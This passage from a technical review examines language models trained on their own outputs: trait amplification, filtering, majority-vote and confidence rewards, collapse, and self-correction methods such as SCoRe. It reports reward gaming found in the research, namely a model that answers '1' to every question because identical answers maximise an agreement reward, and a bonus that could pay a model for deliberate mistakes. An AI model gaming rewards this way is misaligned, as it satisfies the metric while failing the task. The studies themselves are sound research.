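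These losses could occur even if the average update were zero, because random changes to a well-trained network are more likely to damage what it has learned than to improve it. The losses were small compared with GPT-2's decline into repetition, although three rounds may be too few to show the eventual outcome.

### Do tendencies grow?

Traits such as flattery, or a fixed belief about a company's shares, could grow stronger each time a model trains on its own output. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested seven such traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and misanthropy. They gave a model one trait by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples, had it write new text, and trained the next model on that text. Each round started from the original model, so the trait could pass to the next model only through the text. GPT-4o-mini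 scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. The researchers counted it as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

When models were trained on their own chat answers, traits mostly persisted or faded. In one run that began with 24 examples of superstitious optimism, the trait grew until the model wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis. With 26 examples, it nearly disappeared by the sixth round. Ten repeats of one such run, from the same first model but with new random seeds, produced no amplification. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials. In both settings, the text usually became less coherent when a trait grew.

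The results were different when the researchers used DPO. In each pair of answers, they marked the latest model's as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and each round continued training the model from the previous round. Traits grew under a wide range of settings, and the text often stayed coherent, although the sentences became much shorter. The model's range of likely continuations widened at first. When each round started again from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing.

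In the DPO trials, training rewarded whatever distinguished the latest model's text from the original model's, so each round pushed in the same direction. Plain imitation has no such preference. The traits studied were manners and attitudes, and the trials did not test whether a model became more likely to defend a particular false statement.

### What a filter adds

A developer can also have a model write many answers and train it only on some of them. Let a be the share of answers that are right, k the share of right answers that the filter keeps, and m the share of wrong answers that it keeps. Then the share of right answers in the new training data is

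a · k / (a · k + (1 − a) · m)

A filter adds information about the truth only if it keeps a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. If 25% of the answers are right and the filter keeps 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, 57% of the training data is right. If it keeps half of each, the share stays at 25% and half the data is lost. If it keeps 20% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones because the mistakes are more fluent, the share falls to 8%.

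Nakamura and colleagues filtered the text using only the model's own probabilities. They had the 7B model write three times as much text as they needed, then kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. After one round, the average test scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, so the best filter only matched the starting score of 59.9. Perplexity on the original data got worse in all three cases.

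Filters worked much better in arithmetic. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on sums with known answers. The model then answered slightly longer sums and trained on its own answers along with all the earlier data. When the digits were written in reverse order, which makes addition easier for a transformer, the model went from 16-digit to 100-digit sums with near-perfect accuracy and no filter.

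Without a filter, training on ordinary addition failed after a few rounds. The model's wrong answers were often too short, so the researchers removed answers that were clearly shorter than the longest in their batch. Accuracy then stayed above 98% for sums of up to 70 digits. The filter worked without the correct answers, but it relied on the researchers' knowledge that longer sums should have longer answers.

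For multiplication, they trained five models from different random starts and kept an answer only if at least four models agreed on it. When multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the kept answers were right. In terms of the formula, the vote was about 31 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. With both the vote and the length filter, the models multiplied nine-digit numbers almost perfectly after 31 rounds. Without a filter, accuracy on six-digit numbers was 13.7% after seven rounds.

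Agreement was a good indicator of correctness here because separately trained models made different mistakes. Samples from one model are more likely to share a mistake, so a majority vote among them is a less reliable reward. These gains are compatible with the proof that a model's own samples add no information about the truth. The original sums may already contain enough information to work out the rules of arithmetic, even if the model does not learn them in the first round of training.

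### When mistakes enter the training data

Lee and colleagues tested how many mistakes the process could tolerate by adding wrong answers to the training data for reversed addition after 5 or 20 rounds, then continuing for five more. Accuracy held until the share of wrong answers passed a certain level, then collapsed. That level was higher after 20 rounds than after 5. Random numbers did less harm than mistakes that resembled the model's own, such as missing digits or digits off by one. A network can probably learn such regular mistakes more easily and repeat them on new problems.

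The researchers also retested the model on the 19-digit sums that it had answered wrongly and then been trained on. Its accuracy on them fell as training continued, so the model was memorising its mistakes instead of correcting them. It could still do well on longer sums, apparently because it treated the wrong answers as exceptions.

This is direct evidence that training a model on its own text can entrench particular mistakes. The average update was not zero here, because the model's answers were saved and used for training again in later rounds. But a network can memorise wrong answers from any source if they are repeated often enough. The trial did not compare the model's own mistakes with equally common mistakes from another source, so it does not show whether the mistakes persisted because the model made them or only because they were repeated.

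## Training trials: reinforcement learning that rewards agreement

Lee and colleagues took their votes from five separately trained models, whereas majority-vote reinforcement learning takes them all from one model. Each of the model's answers to a question scores 1 if it matches the model's most frequent answer and 0 if it doesn't. As in reinforcement learning with known answers, the update makes answers that score above average more likely. The score depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't reward the model for agreeing with its own reasoning.

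### One update on one question

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question with probability 0.40, a particular wrong answer with probability 0.45, and a third answer with probability 0.15. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote. Let one large update multiply its probability by e, about 2.72, and then rescale all three so that they add up to 1. (The result is the distribution that maximises the average score minus the KL divergence from the starting distribution.) The new probability of the wrong answer is

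0.45 · e / (0.40 + 0.45 · e + 0.15) = 1.22 / 1.77 = 0.69

| Answer | At the start | After one update | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Wrong, most common | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Other | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The first update raises the chance that two samples agree from 38.5% to 53.4%, but lowers accuracy from 40% to 23%. If the correct answer had started with a probability of 45% and the wrong one with 40%, the same update would have raised accuracy to 69%.

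Average accuracy can rise even if accuracy falls on many questions. Suppose the correct answer is the most common one in six of ten such questions and a wrong answer is the most common in the other four. Average accuracy starts at 43%, reaches 50% after one update and 56% after two, and approaches 60%. It rises because the most common answer is right more often than a single sample. But majority voting would have achieved 60% without any training, so on this calculation training only makes single answers as accurate as the vote already was.

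### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of competition-style problems, rewarding answers that matched the model's majority vote in one version and known answers in the other. They tested both versions on problems from American competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC), averaging over 32 answers per problem. When the model was trained on MATH-12K, majority voting produced gains similar to those from known answers. With AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, it did about as well or better over ten passes through the data. With DAPO, a harder collection, majority voting caused accuracy to collapse on all three tests, while training on known answers kept improving it. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also stayed stable when trained with majority voting on MATH-12K and collapsed on DAPO.

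After 1,200 training steps on DAPO, the 7B model gave the answer 1 to every question, surrounded by incoherent text. Asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and a boxed 1. This behaviour earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree and the reward ignores the rest of the text. It is also stable, because when all 32 answers match, each scores 1, the same as the average, so every answer has a weight of 0 and the votes produce no further update. A penalty for moving away from the starting model rose sharply during the collapse but did not prevent it.

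In unfiltered retraining, chance does much of the damage, but here the reward itself favours the collapse.

A small number of known answers is enough to catch the problem in time. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO as a labelled validation set and found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test. Stopping there kept most of the gain. This method uses outside information, but only to decide when to stop.

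Training on easier questions postponed the collapse. In one version, the researchers kept only the third of DAPO that the starting model most often answered correctly. In another, they kept the third on which its samples agreed most, a selection that requires no known answers. Neither version collapsed in three passes, and both came close to the accuracy of training on all of DAPO with known answers. But the average reward soon settled at about 0.9, leaving little to learn from, and the researchers caution that more training could still lead to a collapse.

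### Training on the test questions

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied majority-vote training to the test questions themselves, without using the correct answers. They called this test-time reinforcement learning. The model wrote 64 answers to each question for the vote, and the update used 32 of them. The table shows average accuracy in per cent before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
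|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B without thinking | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | not reported |

Most of these gains are large, and some exceed the limit in the worked example. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports that before training, a vote among 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of the MATH-500 problems. After training, single answers were right 83.4% of the time. A model that only learned to repeat its most common initial answer to each question could not have improved this much, so training on some questions must have improved its answers to others. Zuo and colleagues also found that training on one set of problems raised accuracy on the others.

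Part of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. In a trial described below, Qwen3-8B-Base started at 72.4% on MATH-500 but only 27.8% on GSM8K, where the problems are much easier. The model could clearly do grade-school arithmetic, so its low GSM8K score probably reflects trouble with the format of the questions or answers. Every reward the researchers tried raised that score to at least 77%. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* also cites evidence that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

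The gains on AIME 2024 come from only 30 problems, and Shafayat and colleagues found little danger of collapse when training on so few. After they trained the model on these problems without answers, its samples for nearly every problem agreed on a single answer, yet its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the updates stopped once the samples for each problem agreed. With a steady supply of new and difficult problems, the easiest way to keep raising agreement may be to give the same answer to all of them.

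### Rewards for confidence

A program can also reward a model for being sure of each token. One such reward is the negative of the average entropy:

r = −(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) / T

Here Hₜ is the entropy of the prediction at token t, and T is the length of the answer. In the "So long and thanks for" example, increasing the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.97 would raise this token's contribution to the sum from −1.21 to −0.17. A related reward, self-certainty, measures how far each prediction is from giving every token the same probability.

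These scores directly reward a model for writing text that is easy to continue, which teacher forcing does not. A phrase that repeats endlessly is very easy to continue. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model trained for low entropy repeats itself until its answer reaches the length limit.

Before such failures, confidence rewards can work about as well as majority votes. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the MATH problems, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.4% to 80.2% with either confidence reward, 79.8% with majority votes and 82.6% with known answers. Rewarding self-certainty worked less well for a smaller model trained on harder problems. Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 71.2% to 68.4% after training on DAPO with that reward, but rose to 83.6% with known answers.

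*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards based on votes or confidence and finds that accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. It also proves, under assumptions checked in experiments, that these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, so training helps when the model's confident answers tend to be right. The step at which a model collapsed depended more on what it knew beforehand than on the training settings. That step was also a good predictor of how much the model would gain from training on known answers.

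### How an early lead becomes permanent

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) noted that there was still no formal framework for determining when majority-vote pseudo-labels are reliable. Several papers from the same autumn supply parts of one.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated which answer a model settles on when its two most common answers start with similar probabilities. Each vote uses a limited number of samples, so chance affects which answer wins. In their worked example, the wrong answer is more probable, but the correct answer would still win about 38% of votes that use 32 samples each. A few early wins can put the correct answer in the lead, and the reward then tends to widen that lead.

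Let ζ₀ be the logarithm of the ratio between the two starting probabilities, here ln(0.45/0.40) = 0.118, and let η be the size of each update. If the model has a separate adjustable score for every answer and the updates are small, then

P(the runner-up wins) ≈ P(Z > ζ₀ / (σ√η))

Z is a standard normal variable, and σ measures the noise that the votes add during training. In one simulated case with 8 samples per vote and η = 0.02, the runner-up won 30% of the time. By the formula, cutting η to 0.005 would reduce that to about 15%. Slower training therefore makes the initial favourite more likely to win, whether or not it is correct.

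In a real network, the answers share parameters, so an update that lowers the probability of an unpopular answer can also lower the probability of a leading one. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and used them to predict the outcomes for three models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Their predictions were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. They counted a question as decided once an answer reached a probability of 95%. In runs that they continued to 300 steps, no other answer later took the lead on any of 1,792 decided questions. The models answered with a single letter and wrote no reasoning, so these figures may not apply to long solutions.

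### What exploration can prevent

A developer can add a term to the reward or the loss that keeps a model's answers varied, which researchers call exploration. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how strong this term has to be. In their simplest case, an answer's reward is the probability that another sample matches it, and a term of strength c pulls the model towards giving all n answers equal probability. The outcome depends on two boundaries:

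lower boundary = 1/n

upper boundary = n / (4(n − 1))

With ten possible answers, the boundaries on c are 0.10 and about 0.28. Below 0.10, one answer always ends up in the lead, almost always the one that was most likely at the start. Above 0.28, the model ends up giving all ten answers equal probability. In between, the outcome depends on the starting point. At c = 0.2, with the other answers equally likely, a leading answer grows to about 76% if it starts above about 24% and loses its lead if it starts lower. Majority-vote rewards are harder to counteract, with boundaries of 0.36 and 0.77 for ten answers and 16 samples per vote.

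Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their ranking, so it can keep a correct answer among the samples but can't move it above a wrong one. They then added a bonus for rare answers to majority-vote training on MATH-500. Compared with voting alone, this raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 samples but lowered the accuracy of single answers, so the extra variety is useful only if something else can pick out the correct answer.

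### When wrong votes cancel

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* explains how training with many wrong labels can still improve a model. Each update combines a batch of questions, all of which change the same network. In batches of 64 or more, each question contributed less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question. The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on whether the errors from different questions push the network in the same direction.

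A hundred errors of equal size add up to about ten times one error if their directions are unrelated, but to a hundred times if they all point the same way. The useful part of the update does have a shared direction, so in a large batch it outgrows unrelated errors. Compared with the update from known answers, the part that points elsewhere approaches

ε · (sₑ / s) · √(ρₑ / ρ)

where ε is the share of questions with a wrong vote, sₑ and s are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct updates, and ρₑ and ρ measure how much each of them share a direction. If ρₑ is zero, this part vanishes however many votes are wrong.

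The researchers tested the idea by computing what different rewards would do to the same answers. They measured how closely each update matched the one from known answers by a cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposing ones. These are estimates for Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the sampling noise removed:

| Reward | Answers scored wrongly | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
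| Known answers, randomly flipped | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Known answers, flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Known answers, flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.98 |

The figure slightly above 1 is an estimation error. Flipping by length meant rejecting the longest correct answers and accepting the shortest wrong ones, so the same bias affected every question. Random errors at the same rate did not cause this harm. The cosine for majority votes was indistinguishable from 1 in all five models tested.

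The errors were also small enough in practice that training corrected some wrong majorities. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with 256 problems per step. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 difficult test problems. After training, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as fresh samples from an unchanged model would produce. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement came from what it learned on others.

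Training with known answers still gave better results than training with votes. On MATH-500, single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with known answers. But the accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with known answers. Errors from successive steps also pointed slightly in the same direction, so they built up a little faster than they would by chance. The training comparison covers only one model and 20 steps, and the spread of the model's answers began to change sharply after step 15.

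### Lock-in and collapse are different failures

These accounts seem to disagree about whether a wrong majority can be corrected. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, a well-established one almost never was, while *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* found that about a fifth of wrong majorities were corrected. But the two studies trained their models differently. Hwang and colleagues trained on the same questions repeatedly, so an error on a question returned at every step. In the other study, the corrected problems were not in the training set. Written solutions also contain methods that can help with other problems, whereas a single-letter answer carries over less. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* also predicts trouble when training repeats the same questions.

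But its advice to use fresh and varied questions is hard to reconcile with the DAPO results. Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse on a large, varied set but not on 30 repeated problems. He, Zuo and colleagues likewise found that training on small datasets avoided collapse, even when every initial vote was wrong.

The conflict is smaller if lock-in and collapse are separate failures. A model locks in when it settles on one answer to a particular question, and collapses when it gives the same answer to every question. Training on a few repeated questions risks lock-in, but the updates then stop before much else changes. Training on many hard questions lets both knowledge and bad habits carry over from one question to another. Once a model starts answering 1 to everything, its wrong votes all push it the same way, so they no longer cancel out. This explanation combines results from separate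 studies, and a run of 20 steps is too short to test it.

In an example of such a habit from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, a model trained with majority votes simplified a nested fraction to 109/33, correctly added 109 and 33 to get 142, and then gave 0 as the answer. As in the sugar and wheel questions in the first section, rewarding agreement among samples made the model contradict its own text.

### Changing who votes

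The feedback loop is weaker if the votes don't come from the current model. Shafayat and colleagues took all their labels from the starting model, which made training much more stable and left accuracy about the same. But such labels can't improve. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, labels from the starting model were nearly as accurate as current votes but produced far less of the update that known answers would give.

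Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used a teacher that follows the model slowly. After each step,

new teacher = α · old teacher + (1 − α) · current model

where α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. The teacher's majority vote supplies the label. At α = 0.99, the teacher averages over roughly the last 100 steps, and at 0.9999 over roughly 10,000, which is far longer than the runs of about 300 steps. By the end, the teacher hardly moves.

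They also tried asking each question in two wordings and rewarding an answer to one version only if it matched the answer that won the vote on the other. The figures below show each method's accuracy, in per cent, after training Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO.

| Source of the reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Majority vote | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
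| Self-certainty | 82.0 | 77.6 | 49.9 | 15.0 |
| Low entropy | 79.4 | 80.8 | 45.5 | 15.0 |
| Votes on a rephrased question | 78.4 | 88.0 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
| Slow teacher | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| Slow teacher and rephrasing | 81.6 | 92.3 | 53.8 | 17.7 |
| Known answers | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

The slow teacher beat plain voting on all four tests and stayed stable throughout. It also beat a frozen teacher, which reached 78.0% on MATH-500 and 88.4% on GSM8K. But it scored well below training with known answers on every test except GSM8K. There, several of the model's own rewards did better than known answers, perhaps because that test depends less on new skill. The slow teacher delays the effect of the model's current votes on later labels. It adds no outside information, so a mistake that the model makes consistently from the start will still become the label.

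Rephrasing the questions adds a little more. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the new versions. An error that depends on the wording may lose the vote when the wording changes, but a misconception about the mathematics would remain. On the MATH problems, training with rephrased questions stayed stable and raised accuracy on GSM8K to 93.7%, compared with 89.8% for plain voting. Plain voting on both the original and rephrased versions reached 93.5%, so most of that gain came from having more questions. On DAPO, training with rephrased questions still collapsed.

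Other remedies use the same samples more cautiously. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a vote as a label only when agreement is strong, and it uses negative labels to rule out other answers. Yu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RESTRAIN*, penalise overconfident answers and questions with little agreement. Both methods can discard weak votes, but neither can detect a wrong answer that almost every sample gives.

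Voting also discards information. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, observe that correct solutions to complex tasks are often in the minority, so voting undervalues them. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a majority-vote reward can't contain more information about correctness than the samples do. A better method can use more of that information, but no reward computed from the samples alone can exceed this limit.

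### Checking votes with tools

A calculator or a logic solver can supply evidence that the samples lack. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a second language model translate each solution into a short Python program. If the program's result matched the solution's final answer, that answer counted as five votes instead of one. In the first section's example, 12 of 32 answers shared a wrong number and 8 were correct. If two correct answers passed the check and no wrong ones did, the correct answer would win with 6 + 2 · 5 = 16 votes to 12.

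Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.7% on AIME 2024 before training, 15.8% after training with plain voting and 20.8% after training with checked votes. The difference between the two voting methods is about one and a half of the 30 problems, but checked votes also did better in the other 14 comparisons of models and tests. On the easier MATH-500, the difference was smaller, with 73.0% for plain voting and 74.6% for checked votes.

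The second model scored only 1.7% on AIME itself, so it could not simply have supplied the right answers. Running the code also mattered. Accuracy reached 18.3% when the second model judged solutions without running anything, and 16.7% when the trained model wrote its own checking programs. The latter was barely better than plain voting, although two other models kept nearly all of their gain when they wrote their own programs.

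This is only partly an outside check. Python does the arithmetic independently, but a language model writes the program and may copy a mistake from the solution into it. The check was right about three quarters of the time. Liao and colleagues found that giving verified answers extra weight worked better than discarding all the others, and that a very weak checker could make the labels less stable than plain voting did.

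The benefit was much larger on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The task is to work out who is which. If A says "B is a knave" and B says "A and I are different", then A must be a knave and B a knight. The second model translated solutions into logical statements, and a solver called Z3 checked whether they could all be true. Plain majority voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while voting with solver checks raised it to 78.5%.

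## Training trials: reinforcement learning on reasoning traces with an outside check

When attempts are scored against a known answer, the score doesn't depend on how many of the model's attempts agree. An attempt that makes a mistake and then corrects it scores as high as one that was right throughout would, even if every other attempt reaches the same wrong answer. Training can therefore reward a model for contradicting its own earlier text. The strength of this effect depends on how often the model makes mistakes and how often it already corrects them.

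### The incentive to recover

Suppose that a reasoning trace goes wrong with probability e, and that a trace that has gone wrong recovers with probability r. The probability of a right answer is then

success = (1 − e) + e · r

Suppose a model makes a mistake in a fraction e of its attempts and recovers in a fraction r of those. If e = 0.3 and r = 0.1, then out of 100 attempts 70 never go wrong, 3 recover and 27 fail, so the success rate is 73%. A small rise in r raises the success rate by e times as much, so e measures the pressure to recover. This pressure is zero in training on clean reference text, where no prefix contains a mistake, but a model's own traces do contain mistakes.

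Avoiding mistakes usually raises success more than recovering from them does. With e at 0.3 and r at 0.1, a small fall in e raises success by 1 − r, or 0.9, times as much, which is three times the effect of an equal rise in r. Cutting e to 0.2 would bring success to 82%, while raising r to 0.2 would bring it to 76%. As training makes mistakes rarer, the pressure to recover from them also shrinks.

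A recovery has to happen before training can reinforce it. With eight attempts at a problem, the chance that at least one goes wrong and recovers is 22% in this example. If r were 0.001, the chance would be about 0.2%, and if the model never recovered by chance, training would do nothing to encourage recovery. The same limit applies to whole problems. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes, divides the usual weight, an attempt's score minus the average, by the standard deviation of the scores. If one attempt in eight is right, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to training.

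A score for the final answer also doesn't penalise a wrong step that still ends in the right answer. A model that writes that 3 × 17 is 41, adds 9 and reports 60 gets full marks, and the update makes every token of that answer more likely, including the 41. When a model makes a mistake and corrects it, the update also reinforces both the mistake and the correction. In the earlier example, the 27 failures more than offset this reinforcement of mistakes, but the pressure against mistakes, 1 − r, weakens as recovery becomes reliable.

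### Training a model to correct its first answer

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a model could correct its own answers on a second attempt. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved a problem from the MATH set, then was prompted that its solution might contain an error and that it should correct any error. The prompt did not indicate whether the first answer was right. Before training, second attempts were less accurate than first attempts because the model changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The figures are percentages of all problems.

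| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8 | 59.4 | not reported | not reported |
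| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The imitation methods used ordinary fine-tuning on transcripts that the model had written before this training and that a program had checked against known answers. A model trained only on successful corrections learned to change right answers too. When the paired data also included pairs in which both answers were right, the model stopped changing its answers at all. Kumar and colleagues call this behaviour collapse.

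The transcripts also went out of date. During fine-tuning, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by its original version, but worse at correcting the first attempts it was now producing. This result supports a form of the exposure-bias complaint, since the model needed practice on its current mistakes and the old transcripts did not supply it. Both sets of mistakes came from versions of the same model, so the prefixes have to be on-policy, meaning written by the current version, rather than just model-written.

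Reinforcement learning supplies on-policy prefixes, but rewarding correct second attempts did not by itself teach the model to correct its mistakes. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not widen, and the model soon learned to keep its first answer. On the training problems, a model that gets the first answer right and repeats it scores as well as one that corrects a wrong first answer. In the formula, training lowered e and left r unchanged.

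SCoRe, the method Kumar and colleagues proposed, works in two stages to prevent this. In the first, it rewards right second attempts while a strong penalty holds the first attempts close to the original model's, so there are still mistakes to correct. In the second, it rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α · (score of the second attempt − score of the first)

If α = 2, for example, a second attempt receives a reward of 1 + 2 = 3 for fixing a mistake, 1 for repeating a right answer and −2 for spoiling a right answer. The total over both attempts is then 3 for fixing a mistake but only 2 for being right twice, so a model could in principle get more reward by making a deliberate mistake and then fixing it. On MATH, first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%, so this evidently did not happen on a large scale.

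SCoRe turned an 11.2-point loss in accuracy between the first and second attempts into a 4.4-point gain. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones, so the model mostly learned when to keep its first answer. It also fixed a larger share of its wrong first answers, up from about 10% to 14.5%. The gain between attempts was 2.6 points without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage of training.

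Correction improved more on programming problems. After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 52.4% of problems on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second. It corrected a wrong first answer on 15.2% of all problems, compared with 7.9% before training. Fine-tuning on pairs did almost as well as SCoRe at repairing programs written by another model, PaLM 2 (59.8% against 60.6%). But when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. The two tests used different problems, so who wrote the programs may not explain the whole difference.

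A newer method removes doubtful text from the prefix before the model can build on it. In *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026), a program divided each trace into segments and measured the model's uncertainty in each, mainly from its entropy. When the uncertainty passed a threshold, the program erased the segment and the model rewrote it from the same prefix. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 21.5% to 39.9% with GRPO and to 44.8% with erasing. On AIME 2026, it rose from 25.3% to 45.8% with GRPO and to 51.3% with erasing.

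Erasing lowers the number of mistakes that later text depends on, which helps even a model with a low r. But it removes only mistakes the model is unsure about. A model that writes 41 with high confidence would keep it, and the entropy measurements described earlier showed that models tend to be more confident when reading their own text.

### Recovery from planted mistakes

Models that reason at length often write "Wait" and check themselves, and in the running-sum task thinking protected them from wrong totals in earlier turns. A harder test places the mistake inside the reasoning trace. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, wrote the start of models' traces and let the models continue, object or start again. These openings were empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered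 question, or a wrong solution to the right question, written by a small model.

The tests mainly used DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming. Without an inserted opening, all the models averaged above 70% accuracy. Every kind of inserted opening lowered accuracy, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original score. When asked separately, the models could nearly always tell that an irrelevant opening was irrelevant, yet they often continued from it in their own reasoning trace. They were much worse at recognising wrong solutions, which partly explains why they failed to recover from them.

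Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of a wrong solution or a full-length trace about an altered question raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but accuracy still reached at most about half the undisturbed score. Telling the model in the prompt to look for mistakes had almost no effect.

Larger models were not more robust. When the reasoning began with a short irrelevant passage, the smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures and found that in 29 it had re-checked itself at least once, but only within the irrelevant line of reasoning. Words such as "Wait" are therefore weak evidence that a model is reconsidering the assumption that caused its error.

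These results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than they may appear, partly because the R1-Distill models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces. The EXAONE Deep models, which did undergo reinforcement learning, showed the same weakness in larger models after short irrelevant openings. But all the openings came from outside the model's current trace, and a model may recover better from the kinds of mistake it met in training. Yang and colleagues considered studying mistakes in undisturbed traces, but judged them hard to define and locate.

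Wrong drafts in the prompt made GPT-OSS-20B perform worse even when it had recognised them as wrong. Cheng and colleagues tried to fix this by fine-tuning the model to start a fresh solution after rejecting a draft. They used 40,000 wrong drafts and 40,000 right ones. For each wrong draft, they joined two texts that GPT-OSS-20B had written separately: a check that found the draft incorrect and a solution written without any draft. For each right draft, they followed a check with a short template that reused the answer. They used known answers to decide which checks and drafts to keep.

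They compared this with GRPO, which rewarded only the final answer, on the same mathematics problems. The figures are percentages on hard subsets of two competitions, the AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Competition | No draft, original | Wrong draft, original | Wrong draft, fallback training | Wrong draft, GRPO | Right draft, original | Right draft, fallback training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
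| AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 40.6 | 22.5 | 73.1 | 50.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 17.6 | 70.3 | 44.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 21.2 | 27.8 | 24.4 | 76.8 | 49.1 |

Fallback training helped most on AIME 2024, which contributed only 10 problems. On the other benchmarks, the model still scored far lower than it did without a draft. The training also lowered scores by 22 to 28 points when the draft was correct, although half of the training examples taught the model to reuse correct drafts. Cheng and colleagues see a trade-off between resisting wrong text and using correct text.

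GRPO gained between 1.9 and 5.0 points. The researchers attribute GRPO's smaller gains to the reward, which can favour a right answer but does not show the model how to start afresh. Fallback training did provide examples of this, using ordinary next-token prediction on text in which a rejected draft leads to a new solution. For this skill, the content of the training text mattered more than whether the model generated it during training. An outside check rewards recovery, but training on examples of recovery can be more efficient where the model seldom recovers unaided.

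### A teacher that scores the student's own text

On-policy distillation combines the student's own prefixes with a stronger teacher's advice at every token. Ordinary distillation, in which the student imitates the teacher's text, has the same weakness as behaviour cloning, which Thinking Machines call compounding error. In the common on-policy version that *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) sets out, the weight on each token is

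A = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

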